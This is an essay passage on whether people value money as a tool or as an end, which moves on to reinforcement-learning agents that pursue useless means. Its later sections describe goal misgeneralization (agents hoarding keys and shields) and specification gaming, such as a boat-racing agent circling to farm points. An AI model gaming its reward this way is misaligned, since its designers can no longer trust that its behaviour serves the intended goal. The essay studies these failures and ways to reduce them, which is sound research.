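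Skinner explained money as a generalized reinforcer. Because money has been paired with food, shelter and company, it strengthens behaviour much as they do. Lea and Webley call this a pure drug theory because it does not require people to understand what money is for. A psychologist who thinks that people do understand what tokens are for would count it as a tool theory.

That seems to me to run together two separate matters, how a motive works and whether it serves a function.

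A pigeon can get grain by pecking for a coloured light without understanding anything about schedules. Similarly, conditioning could give someone a desire for money that reliably leads to food. Federico Sanabria made the related point in a commentary that conditioning works the same way whether or not the final reward benefits the learner.

The idea that a means can become an end is much older than either theory. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that people at first want money only for what it buys, but many come to desire it for itself, and this desire can keep growing while the desires money could satisfy fade. Georg Simmel, a German sociologist, wrote in 1900 that people come to desire money for itself because its possible uses are unlimited. Simmel's miser values all other goods only as ways to get money. In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport called the general process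 functional autonomy, in which a motive grows out of an older one and then continues without it.

Mill's version is the easiest to test because it predicts that someone will want more money while wanting fewer of the things money buys. Most of Lea and Webley's evidence is less direct.

### Coins that look too large

In 1947 Bruner and Goodman found that children overestimated the size of coins compared with physically similar objects. Later experiments qualified the result, but Lea and Webley consider the basic effect sound. In 1981 Lea found that people remembered old British coins as larger than the identical coins under their new decimal names. The coins bought less under the new names because of a decade of rapid inflation. Furnham found a similar effect with an obsolete pound note, as did other researchers in other countries.

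Lea and Webley think that the value of money interferes with ordinary perception, and they see no obvious way for a tool theory to explain this. But the remembered size seems to have followed purchasing power, since people remembered the coin as bigger under its old name, from a time when it bought more. If anything, this ties the effect to the coin's usefulness. People may also have learned that larger coins in a set are usually worth more, and used a coin's value to guess at a size they only half remembered. Misjudging a coin's size also doesn't show that people want the coin for itself.

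### Money illusion

If prices rise by 5% in a year and an employer raises wages by 3%, the new wage buys 1.03/1.05 = 0.981 of what the old one did, a loss of 1.9%. A wage cut of 1.9% with stable prices would reduce purchasing power by the same amount. Someone who accepts the raise but resents the cut is responding at least partly to the number on the payslip, a tendency economists call money illusion.

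Many economists long dismissed money illusion, but experiments and surveys have since found it. Lea and Webley also list signs of it among shoppers, investors and small firms that borrow, and in donations to charity after a change of currency. In the United States, it seems to have helped reduce the value of fathers' child support payments, because judges, lawyers and parents didn't allow enough for inflation. Lea and Webley argue that a pure tool theory is wrong if the appeal of money is even partly separate from what it can do.

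Money illusion shows that people don't always know what their money will buy, but they can still want it for what it buys, just as a carpenter who misreads a tape measure still wants it for carpentry. Shafir and colleagues, who ran one of the surveys, think the illusion arises because people struggle to keep both the nominal and the real amount in mind. On that explanation, people want purchasing power but estimate it badly.

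A cached value would produce the same mistake. If the purchasing power of a banknote falls by 5% a year, and each year its owner corrects the stored estimate by half of the error, the estimate settles at about 5.6% above the true value. To show that people also like large numbers of pounds for their own sake, an experimenter would have to tell them exactly what each sum buys and find that they still prefer the larger number.

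### When a currency dies

Rapid inflation comes close to the extinction test that the animal experiments mostly lacked, because banknotes that people have used all their lives to buy almost everything become nearly worthless. If people had come to want banknotes for their own sake, they should still want them to some degree afterward.

Money seems to keep very little of its influence on behaviour once it loses its value. Lea and Webley accept that people lose interest in a collapsing currency very quickly, as a tool theory predicts. In a commentary, Paul Romanowich, Edmund Fantino and Stephanie Stolarz-Fantino reproduced a 1923 photograph of a German woman lighting a fire with a pile of marks. They argue that extinction explains what happens to such money, and that devalued tokens usually influence behaviour only briefly.

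The speed is also hard to explain with the slow learner of the last example. If the note lost half its purchasing power every year, that learner would value it at two and a half times its true worth after three years. Real people either learn faster, which is plausible when they shop every day, or understand what inflation will do to their savings and act before they learn it from experience.

Lea and Webley point out that some attachment remains. People keep old or foreign notes for no good reason, and those who have given up on their own currency are still eager to get dollars. But dollars still buy things, and people lose almost nothing by keeping a few old notes in a drawer. The notes may also serve as souvenirs or as a small bet that the currency will recover. A better measure of attachment would be how much someone would give up to keep them.

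People can also resist new money that works well. The British press was hostile when a coin replaced the pound note in 1983, and Americans largely rejected the Susan B. Anthony dollar coin of 1979. Electronic purses, cards that stored money on a chip, failed in several countries despite their technical advantages. Lea and Webley conclude that people become attached to the physical objects. However, money is useful only if other people accept it, so it is sensible to avoid a new form until others have taken it up. Caskey and St Laurent explained the failure of the dollar coins in this purely practical way. But credit and debit cards spread quickly in many countries.

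### Why money makes a poor present

Young adults in Britain thought it wrong to give their mothers money, even though money lets the recipient buy exactly what she wants. People generally expect the giver of money to be older or of higher status than the recipient, and they feel awkward about paying a neighbour for a favour. A book token is often acceptable where cash isn't, even though it has a printed price and buys only books. Lea and Webley argue that if money were only a tool, it would always be an acceptable substitute for what it buys, so it must also affect people in some other way that they sometimes want to avoid.

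This is the weakest of the four arguments for wanting money as an end, because it concerns people who decline to use money. Reluctance to give one's mother cash as a present doesn't suggest a craving for cash. A present also has to do more than transfer wealth. David Booth observed in a commentary that giving money instead of something chosen for the recipient shows a lack of empathy, and a book token at least shows that the giver knows the recipient reads. The rules also vary between cultures. In Ghana a gift of money can be a sign of respect, and in Cyprus some occasions require it.

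Arthur Markman and colleagues, in another commentary, counted such taboos as evidence for the tool theory. They argued that people object to paying a friend because they recognize money as a tool that would turn the friendship into a market relationship. The theories need sharper predictions if two groups of psychologists can cite the same facts as evidence for opposite theories. Don Ross and David Spurrett complained that the distinction between tools and drugs excludes nothing, since food and sex also serve biological functions on some occasions and not on others.

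Questionnaires about money are similarly open to interpretation. People's feelings about whether money is good or evil are nearly independent of how carefully they budget. Lea and Webley infer that money has both tool-like and drug-like properties. But the finding is also consistent with money being only a tool, since someone can dislike a tool, such as a chainsaw, and still use it carefully.

The miser would be much better evidence, since a true miser fits Mill's description. But Ross and Spurrett think that people who hoard money purely to have it are extremely rare, and Lea and Webley agree in their reply that misers are unusual. Misers are also hard to recognize, because a person who never spends anything may be terrified of poverty.

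### Instincts for trading and playing

Lea and Webley admit that the drug theory is weak unless it names the natural incentives that money imitates. They propose two, one of which is an instinct to trade. The biologist Robert Trivers showed in 1971 how evolution could favour helping unrelated individuals who are likely to help in return. Lea and Webley argue that people who enjoyed such exchanges would also have gained more allies, so evolution may have given us a liking for exchange in itself. Money makes exchange easier, but it could also give people the feeling of a successful trade when they have no real prospect of one, much as saccharin gives the taste of sugar.

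The proposal explains the trouble with gifts quite well. Close relatives help one another without tracking what they owe, while strangers expect prompt and exact repayment. A person who pays a relative treats them like a stranger and may lose a more valuable kind of help.

The drug theory explains the rest of the evidence less well. George Ainslie asked in a commentary why a taste for trade or play should make coins look larger, or make people overlook inflation. Siegfried Dewitte argued that an instinct for reciprocity should make people as keen to pay what they owe as to collect what others owe them, yet many are happy to live on credit. Lea and Webley replied that people often prefer to pay in advance, at least for things they will soon use up, such as prepaid phones and transit tickets.

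Their other candidate is object play. Children like to carry, swap and handle small things, and coins suit this well. Gordon Burghardt, who had just written a book on animal play, was disappointed that the argument took only two paragraphs. He noted that researchers had rarely shown by experiment what play is for, even in young animals. Russell Belk added that children's early play with toys is more about possession than exchange.

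One of Lea and Webley's own examples also counts against a simple version of the idea, in which people hold on to money because they enjoy handling it. When the pound coin replaced the note, an experiment found that people spent the coins faster. On this version, they should have spent the coins more slowly, since a coin is presumably more enjoyable to handle than a note.

Lea and Webley predicted that abstract forms of money, such as bank balances, would be less effective tools because no one can play with them. They mention stories about people who can't control their spending when a new form of payment appears. A tool theory can also explain these stories, because a card doesn't show how much money is left. Pigeons also saved fewer tokens when they could no longer see how many they had.

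Other commentators suggested different instincts. Booth and Paul Bouissac proposed hoarding, which many animals do with food and some do with useless objects. This would connect money to the animal evidence more directly than trade does. Lea and Webley answered that most people don't collect money, and that they save less than they intend. Paul Jorion and Kevin Kniffin preferred the desire for status. Lea and Webley replied that this makes money a tool for getting status, and that money is more directly connected with trade. They allowed that several instincts may be involved.

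### The operant account as both theories at once

Simon Kemp and Randolph Grace disputed the classification of Skinner's theory. They argued that a conditioned reinforcer both signals that a better situation has begun and is attractive in itself. The first property makes it like a tool and the second makes it like a drug, so Skinner's theory combines the tool and drug theories. Kemp and Grace doubted that anyone could easily distinguish it from Lea and Webley's own theory.

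This view fits the animal experiments better than choosing between the tool and drug theories, since tokens in those experiments seemed to work both as signals and as reinforcers. But something can be attractive without being an end in itself, because a cached value can also make it attractive.

Kemp and Grace also pointed out that money protects against bad outcomes. In a 1953 experiment, dogs learned to jump a hurdle to avoid an electric shock, and kept jumping vigorously long after the experimenters had switched the shocks off. A dog that always jumps in time never discovers that it no longer needs to. Similarly, someone who works constantly for fear of poverty may never find out that poverty is no longer a threat. This person could look exactly like Mill's lover of money, still saving long after any plan to spend the money has gone, yet want it only as a means to safety.

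The same mechanism could protect a cached value from correction. The earlier advice for telling a cached value from an end was to let the learner discover that the token leads to nothing. That works for a token that brings food, because the learner easily notices when no food comes. But if a token keeps something bad away, the learner sees no difference between the token working and the token no longer being needed.

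Kemp and Grace used frequent-flyer points to test the drug theory itself. Airlines present these points much like money, with accounts and balances, but the points buy far fewer things. If money has both drug and tool properties, the points should keep much of the drug properties but lose much of the tool properties, so people should pay more for them than they are worth.

| Study | What people would pay | Estimated worth |
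|---|---|---|
| UK, 100 air miles | about £23 | £7 to £12 |
| New Zealand, 1,000 points, scheme members | median NZ$50 | NZ$12.50 from cheap fares, or NZ$3.61 by the airline's own estimate of its cost |
| New Zealand, 1,000 points, non-members | median NZ$20 | same |

People did offer more than the points were worth, and members offered more than non-members. Lea and Webley welcomed this as support. But the simplest explanation is that few people know what a point buys. Members may also have been keener on points before they joined, and for a member just short of a free flight, another 1,000 points can be worth far more than average. If people still overpaid after the experimenter told them what the points would buy, ignorance would no longer explain it.

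In their reply, Lea and Webley objected that operant psychologists had too little evidence for a generalized reinforcer in animals. Researchers had shown that a token can become a reinforcer, but had found it hard to link one token to several goods, so they hadn't shown that such a token works whatever the animal needs. Successful token economies with people didn't provide that evidence, since patients on a ward already understood money. The later pigeon experiments with white tokens have partly answered this objection, though they gave little sign that a generalized token has any effect beyond that of the goods it can be exchanged for.

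An experiment that Markman and colleagues describe suggests that even the value people place on money depends on their current needs. At the end of a long lecture, researchers approached German students who smoked. Some stayed in the classroom with a cup of coffee, which increased their need for a cigarette, while others had coffee outside and could smoke. Each student could then buy raffle tickets for 25 pfennigs. The prize was three cartons of cigarettes for half of the students and about the same value in cash for the other half. The draw was a week away, so neither prize could satisfy a craving that day.

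Students who needed a cigarette were slightly keener on the cigarette raffle than those who had just smoked. But the students who needed a cigarette rarely bought tickets for the cash raffle, while those who had smoked bought them fairly often. Markman and colleagues conclude that people with a strong craving don't treat money as a tool, since the students could have bought cigarettes with the cash. They call this behaviour drug-like. But this result is also a problem for Skinner's prediction that a generalized reinforcer will work whatever the person's momentary condition. And it doesn't support the idea that money has become an end, because the students who badly wanted something else seem to have lost interest in money.

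### Money in the brain

Brain scans show that money activates some of the same regions as food and drugs. Harold Mouras reviewed the early studies in a commentary on Lea and Webley's article. Breiter and colleagues (2001) scanned people during a game of chance and found activity in the nucleus accumbens and other areas that also respond to cocaine in regular users. Knutson and colleagues (2001) found that activity in the nucleus accumbens of eight volunteers rose in proportion to the amount of money they expected to win, but did not rise when they expected to lose. Later work by the same group linked an area of the prefrontal cortex to receiving the expected money.

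Lea and Webley particularly emphasize a 2004 experiment by McClure and colleagues. Immediate payments activated brain areas associated with immediate reward, even though participants received them as vouchers for an online bookshop and had to wait days for anything they bought. Lea and Webley argue that, under a tool theory, the brain should respond to money as it does to a delayed reward.

But a brain that learns by temporal differences should respond as soon as it receives good news, as the brains of Schultz's monkeys did at the signal for juice. So a response to the voucher is what we would expect if its value came entirely from books. The overlap with cocaine also doesn't show that money is a drug in Lea and Webley's sense, because a brain area that tracks expected reward will respond to anything a person looks forward to.

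Ross and Spurrett drew nearly the opposite lesson from this research. They argued that the studies had found a flexible ability to learn what rewards are worth in many settings, and that no one had found a part of the brain devoted to trade. This flexible ability makes a special trading instinct less necessary. They added that problem gamblers behave like addicts but don't seem to value money for its own sake. These gamblers use money as a tool to get their drug, which is gambling.

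Giorgio Ascoli and Kevin McCabe suggested that two learning systems compete for control of behaviour. One, centred on the striatum, uses temporal-difference learning and might correspond to the drug theory. The other, in the prefrontal cortex, works towards goals and might correspond to the tool theory. Their proposal resembles the distinction between cached values and planning, and researchers can test it without deciding whether money is a metaphorical drug. One useful test would be to scan people's brain responses to a voucher for some time after they learn that it no longer buys anything.

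### Choosing points over ice cream

Ainslie described acquaintances who felt tempted to drive farther for cheaper petrol than the savings justified. Saving money had become a game they found rewarding even when it lost them money. Since the early 2000s, several experiments have tried to produce this kind of mistake in controlled conditions by separating what people earn from what they get in the end.

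In *Medium Maximization*, Hsee and colleagues (2003) define a medium as a token, such as points or money, that people receive as the immediate reward for their effort. In the experiment summarized in AcaWiki's *Medium maximization*, one group of students chose between working six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream and working seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the vanilla.

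A second group had the same choice, except that the six-minute task earned 60 points and the seven-minute task earned 100. Students could exchange 50 to 99 points for the vanilla, or 100 for the pistachio. More than half of this group chose the longer task and took the pistachio. The work and the ice cream were the same for both groups, and the points had no other use. Three further studies in the same paper found similar effects.

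Hsee and colleagues describe three ways in which a medium can mislead:

- **Advantage.** The longer task pays 40 more points for one more minute, which looks like an excellent deal if one forgets what the points buy.
- **Certainty.** A medium can make an uncertain option look certain. For example, someone may be sure of earning 100 points but unsure whether the points will bring a prize.
- **Linearity.** A medium can hide diminishing returns. Each extra hour might earn another 10 points, while every further 10 points buys a smaller improvement in the prize.

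Spiller and Ariely (2020) cite research on both medium maximization and money illusion, and conclude that people attend to a medium beyond its effect on what they finally consume.

The students' choice is hard to explain if they simply compared the two outcomes. They probably applied a rule from ordinary life, where a larger payment usually buys something better. The higher price may also have made the pistachio seem better. An experimenter could test that explanation by telling students that a coin toss had decided which flavour would require more points. It is less likely that the students had come to value points as an end, because they had only just encountered them and exchanged them for ice cream at the first opportunity. The points had no long history of pairing that could have given them a value of their own.

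### Earning more than one can eat

It is hard to prove that anyone earns too much in real life, because people have many good reasons to save. Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Overearning*, therefore designed a task that removed as many of those reasons as possible. As Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) describes, participants listened to pleasant piano music and could press a button that interrupted it with a noise like someone sawing wood. Enough presses earned a chocolate. In a second phase they could eat the chocolates they had earned, but they knew from the start that they couldn't take any home.

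High earners needed 20 presses for each chocolate and low earners needed 120. The high earners earned an average of 10.7 chocolates and ate 4.3, while the low earners earned 2.5.

On these averages, the high earners pressed about 214 times, although 86 presses would have paid for everything they ate. With the other 128 presses, they listened to a saw to earn chocolates they left behind. The low earners pressed about 300 times and would have needed 516 presses to earn 4.3 chocolates. So the two groups' effort differed much less than it would have if both had aimed for the chocolates they wanted. Hsee and colleagues call this mindless accumulation, meaning that people work until they are tired rather than until they have enough.

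Some participants may have earned extra chocolates in case they were hungrier than expected, since they had to decide how much to earn before they started eating. But six spare chocolates is a large margin for someone who eats four. Others may have pressed the button because they were bored or assumed the experimenter wanted them to.

A second experiment made the surplus harmful. Participants earned jokes instead of chocolates, and all the jokes they earned appeared on a screen within three minutes. The best number averaged 6.6, which allows about 27 seconds for each joke. Participants who received no advice earned 11.3, leaving about 16 seconds for each. Another group, whom the researchers first asked to think about how many jokes they wanted, earned 6.9 and was significantly happier at the end.

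The effect of the question is probably the most informative result. If people had wanted a large stock of jokes for its own sake, thinking about how many they could enjoy shouldn't have made them stop near the best number. They seem to have been able to plan all along but hadn't done so, like the rats that planned for one cue but not for another. Hsee and colleagues also found that preventing people from earning too much could make them happier.

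These experiments show that the habit of earning can continue after the earnings stop being useful, even when they are chocolates or jokes rather than money. They don't show an attachment to tokens, because chocolates and jokes are enjoyable in themselves. Outside the laboratory, it is much harder to tell when earnings stop being useful, because a person can save money for an emergency or leave it to children. Chicago Booth Review quotes Hsee as suggesting only that the result may apply to real working lives.

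## Game-playing agents that collected useless keys

A program that plays a maze game has collected useless keys, much as the people who sat through the noise of a saw went on earning chocolates after it stopped being useful, and left them behind. The program's behavior is in one way easier to study, because the programmers wrote the reward function and know that it gave no reward for collecting keys.

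In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues built the game Keys and Chests from a 2019 suggestion by Matthew Barnett. An agent (a program that chooses actions) moves around a maze. If it touches a key, the key goes into an inventory shown in the top right corner of the screen. If it touches a chest while it has a key, the chest opens and uses up the key. Only opening a chest brings reward. In the terms of the animal experiments, the key is a token that the agent exchanges for an opened chest.

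The agent was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested under the same rules in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory, leaving chests unopened.

Koch and colleagues describe the agent's aim as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, but the evidence for this is mostly descriptive. The average reward was much lower in the test mazes than in training, but that could also happen if the agent were clumsy in unfamiliar mazes. The agent still found its way to one key after another, which is better evidence against clumsiness.

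### Why every key looked useful

The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated mazes, using the proximal policy optimization algorithm. The agent's actor chooses a move based on the picture on the screen. Its critic estimates the total future reward from the same picture, so it works as a store of cached values. When a move turns out better than the critic estimated, the algorithm makes the actor more likely to repeat it, much as the prediction error strengthened the lever press in the earlier example.

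Suppose a training maze has 3 keys and 6 chests, and each chest gives a reward of 1. Every key can open a chest, so each is worth nearly 1. In a test maze with 6 keys and 3 chests, three keys are worth nearly 1 each and the other three are worth nothing. An agent that heads for every key in sight does well in the first maze but wastes time in the second, because its training did little to teach it to distinguish keys it needs from spare ones.

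Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to pursue keys because collecting keys is a less sparse objective than opening chests. I doubt this explains much, since keys were scarcer than chests in training, and an agent that uses all its keys opens one chest for every key it collects. The scarcity of keys seems a better explanation. Keys limited how much reward the agent could get, and there were so many chests that it would soon come across one without seeking it out.

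The penalty for collecting a spare key is also small. The algorithm discounts reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a 30-step detour before the last chest lowers that chest's value from 1 to about 0.97 (0.999³⁰). The agent loses much more if it runs out of time before opening the chest. A handful of mazes with many keys might therefore have done little to correct the agent's behavior, and later experiments support this.

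### Shields without monsters

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar problem with shields. The agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gets a reward of 1 for each apple and loses 1 for each collision with a monster. If it has a shield, it loses nothing, and the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The agent can carry up to ten shields but gets no reward for picking them up.

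The best plan is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone. Agents trained on 25-step games had almost no experience without monsters, because some were nearly always left when the game ended. In 200-step test games, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields. They ended up with more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step games.

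The agents didn't ignore the apples altogether. Their behaviour fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when there were monsters. Shah and colleagues point out that the short games contained enough information to learn the difference, since the agents sometimes collected apples and received reward for them, but never for shields.

Training on games of 100 steps prevented the problem. Those agents behaved almost exactly like the ones trained on 200 steps, and once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random. For each game length, the researchers trained ten agents from scratch and averaged the results of eight, leaving out the best and the worst. The longer games gave these new agents some experience of a world in which shields are useless, rather than correcting agents that had already learned to overvalue them.

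Shah and colleagues' agent kept collecting shields, which prevent a loss, even though its input showed the whole grid and there were no monsters on it. Missing information therefore can't explain the agent's behavior, though it may explain why the dogs kept jumping a hurdle, since they couldn't find out that the shocks had stopped.

The term **goal misgeneralization** comes from this group, and Koch and colleagues adopted it in a later version of their paper. Shah and colleagues define it as a failure in which the agent can still do what its designers intended, but its behaviour in the new conditions fits some other goal. Under this definition, the agent need not represent that goal internally or desire it. Goal misgeneralization also differs from the problem of a badly written reward, such as one given for acquiring the means; in both of these games the reward was correct.

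### Choosing mazes by regret

An obvious way to stop agents from collecting surplus keys is to train them on some mazes with many keys. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured what share of such mazes is needed in their version of Keys and Chests. Their ordinary mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and their key-rich mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. A game ended after 128 steps, or earlier if the agent had opened as many chests as the maze allowed. With standard training, which draws mazes at random from a fixed mixture, agents collected too many keys unless at least about 10% of the mazes were key-rich.

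Standard training can leave the error uncorrected because it maximizes the average reward. Suppose the best possible score in every maze is 1, and an agent that collects every key scores 1 in ordinary mazes but only 0.4 in key-rich ones. If 1% of the mazes are key-rich, its average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.994. Training never finds a perfect agent, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average, it may well stop with this one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that an agent pursuing the wrong goal can count as nearly optimal if the share of mazes that expose the error is no larger than the shortfall training allows. They prove that such an agent is possible, not that training will produce it.

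Their alternative uses regret, defined for each maze as

regret = best possible score − the agent's score.

The agent above has a regret of 0 in ordinary mazes and 0.6 in key-rich ones. In minimax-regret training, an adversary picks the mazes where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce that regret. The adversary would keep choosing key-rich mazes until the agent stopped wasting time on keys, however rare those mazes were originally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training brings the worst-case regret within 0.01 of its minimum, the agent scores within 0.01 of the best possible average on any mixture of the available mazes. They assume that the agent can see the whole maze, the adversary can choose any maze the agent might later face, and the reward is correct in all of them.

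Real training methods only approximate this. The more flexible of the two methods in the paper keeps a stock of mazes with high regret, trains on them repeatedly, and adds slightly altered copies. The researchers calculated regret exactly by having a program check 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests in each maze. With exact regret, the method worked at every proportion they tried, down to one key-rich maze in 100,000.

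No one can calculate the best possible score for most tasks, so the researchers also tried substituting the agent's highest score so far in the same maze. In Keys and Chests, this version did worse than standard training. An agent rarely gets a high score by chance in a maze with only three chests, so the substitute was too low and the regret looked small. The adversary then skipped the mazes that the agent most needed to practice on.

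Abdel Sadek and colleagues also measured how many keys the agents carried. An agent needs at most three in a key-rich maze, and the agents that scored badly there tended to carry more. This is firmer evidence of overcollecting than the description of the original agent. Carrying extra keys isn't always a mistake, since an agent can pick one up on the way to a chest without a detour, but here it went with lower scores.

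In one of the controls, agents trained only on key-rich mazes did poorly in the ordinary ones, where keys were scarce. So both kinds of agent had learned a routine that suited the proportions in their own training and worked badly when those proportions changed. Overcollecting may be one form of a more general error rather than a sign of a special attraction to keys.

### A learner that cannot find out

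Andrade and Hackenberg's pigeons soon earned very few tokens once they could no longer exchange them for anything. The agent in Koch and colleagues' maze would never stop collecting keys, because its network doesn't change during the test. It also has no memory and chooses each move from the current picture alone, so it can't take into account that its last five keys opened nothing. The training algorithm used the reward to adjust the network, but the reward isn't part of the network's input, so after training the programmers could set the reward for a chest to zero without changing the agent's moves.

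Extinction and devaluation therefore can't show why these agents collect keys. An agent that can't learn but keeps collecting them could equally be treating keys as an end, relying on an outdated estimate of their value, or acting out of simple habit. Spoiling the reward, as Parkinson and colleagues did with sugar water, wouldn't help because the agent can't detect the change.

In these mazes, too, keys can still be exchanged, because they open chests. The agent just has more keys than it can use. To end the exchange, an experimenter would have to put the agent in a maze with keys but no chests. It would probably collect all the keys, and we would learn little from that.

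Showing an agent its reward may not be enough to correct it. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and received its past reward as part of its input. In training, it often had a partner that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent kept following and was penalised repeatedly. It did much worse than an agent that moved at random. Its network was no longer learning, and its training had apparently not taught it to stop following when it was penalised.

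Another of their agents did keep learning. It received reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. At first it was bad at chopping, so any improvement increased its reward. Once it was good enough, it cut down nearly all the trees and received almost no reward for a long time. Because it was still learning, it eventually began to leave trees standing when there were few. In other runs, the researchers set the minimum rate of regrowth to zero, and the agent cut down the last tree and never recovered, because it had no more reward to learn from.

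The trees gave reward directly, so they weren't tokens, but the maze agent would presumably also improve if it continued training in key-rich mazes. This wouldn't show why it had collected keys before, because further training can alter any part of a network. It could remove either a fixed preference for keys or an outdated estimate of their value.

### Wanting keys or approaching them

Koch and colleagues write that the agent values collecting keys more than opening chests. They mean this as a description that helps predict its behaviour, and don't assume that the agent explicitly represents the goal. An agent could behave this way either because it seeks to have keys or because it has learned to move towards anything that looks like one.

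The agent tried to reach the keys in its inventory, which suggests that it had learned to approach things that looked like keys. It already had those keys, so reaching them would not have given it more. But an agent that sought to have more keys could do the same if it mistook the inventory for part of the maze.

The agent also opened chests, and each chest used up a key. If its goal had been to have keys, it should have avoided chests. At most, it had come to pursue picking up keys. It looks more like the Brelands' pigs, which kept dropping their coins to root them along the ground again, than like someone who hoards money.

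One way to look further is to examine the critic, as the researchers did with another game in the same paper, CoinRun. In this game, the agent runs through a level full of obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the far right during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The critic's value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no detectable difference. This suggests that the critic had learned to assign value to the end of the level rather than to the coin.

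The critic and the actor had learned different wrong things. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall, so an agent that sought the critic's highest estimate should have stopped there or come back. The actor had apparently learned to keep moving right. Only the actor chooses the moves during a test, so a value stored in the critic needn't influence what the agent does.

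A similar test in Keys and Chests could compare the critic's estimates for a maze just before and after the agent picks up a spare key. If the agent already has a key for every chest, the true gain is zero. An estimate that rose by nearly 1 would be an outdated cached value, like a rat's stored value for the signal of a spoiled food. If the estimate didn't rise but the actor still went for spare keys, that would point to a habit. Even a large rise wouldn't mean the agent valued keys for their own sake, because the critic was trained to predict reward from chests.

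The experimenter could also adapt the rats' new-lever test by adding two unfamiliar switches to the maze, one that puts a key straight into the inventory and one that does nothing. The experimenter then stops rewarding the agent for opening chests and lets it learn again. At first the agent touches the switches only by accident. If having a key has a high stored value, each new key should produce a positive prediction error, and the agent should come to prefer the working switch until the stored value fades. An agent with only a habit of approaching key-shaped objects would have no reason to prefer either switch. The inventory display must not show the keys, because the agent might just chase their pictures.

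### A key with no door

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave similar mazes, written as text, to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, without training it on them. The model had to reach a goal in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

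The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves were suboptimal, but three quarters of those went towards the key. This isn't overwhelming evidence, because random wrong moves would also sometimes bring the model closer to the key.

In a third maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one of them had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. The design resembles the two-lever test proposed earlier for rats. Taking the key doesn't lengthen the route, so a preference for its path would suggest that the key itself attracts the model. But the model might have favoured that path anyway. The fairest baseline is how often it takes the same path when the key isn't there, which may not be 50%.

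Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the instructions. Nothing in these mazes had paired a useless key with reward. If the suggestion is right, the key's attraction came from text about other games.

The instructions may be a simpler explanation. They described how keys and doors work even when the maze had no door, and they stressed that the model must pick up the key before it can open the door. A model that fetched the key may have been following this advice too literally. The researchers could check by leaving the advice out, or by calling the object a pebble. If the model collected pebbles just as often, then any labelled object would produce the behaviour, and the association with games would not explain it.

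Arghal and colleagues also trained small networks to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, where it represented itself and the goal in mazes without keys. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map, so many of the model's apparent lapses may have been errors about where things were. The same method could show whether the model had represented the goal as near the useless key or had located the goal correctly and gone to the key anyway.

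## Reward functions that pay for the means

In Keys and Chests, the agent learned the wrong thing from a correct reward function. Designers can also err by writing the means into the reward. If they had given a reward of 0.2 for each key, collecting spare keys would have been a good way to earn reward.

A reward like this makes the key an end in itself, so extinction wouldn't stop the agent from seeking it. Even if the agent kept learning for years in a maze without chests, it would keep collecting keys because each one would still give a reward of 0.2.

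Designers have a good reason to reward the means to a goal. An agent rewarded only at the end of a long task may never get there by accident, and then it has nothing to learn from. Reward shaping adds rewards along the way, so the agent can start learning before it ever finishes the task. Evolution may have done the same, since animals seem to have inborn desires for food and play, which serve reproduction only indirectly.

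### The bicycle and the boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned rewards for the half or so of each lap that brought it closer to the goal and received no penalty for the rest.

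In a passage quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), Randløv and Alstrøm wrote that the bicycle circled its starting point. So the rewards for progress hadn't even brought it near the goal, which Marklund and colleagues describe it as circling.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar case in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

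Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, treat the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best strategy. The bicycle case is not quite the same, because Randløv and Alstrøm added rewards to guide their agent towards a goal, whereas OpenAI used the game's existing score. If finishing the race earned no points of its own, only the researchers regarded hitting targets as a means to finishing it.

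### How small a payment does harm

Marklund and colleagues use a three-state example to show that even a small reward for a means can lead to the worst possible result. Suppose the terminal reward is 100 and the chance of leaving the common state is 0.01 at each attempt.

| State | True reward per step | Where the agent can go next |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | It can stay or try to reach the instrumental state, which works one time in 100 |
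| Instrumental | −1 | It can stay or move to the terminal state |
| Terminal | 100 | It always returns to the common state |

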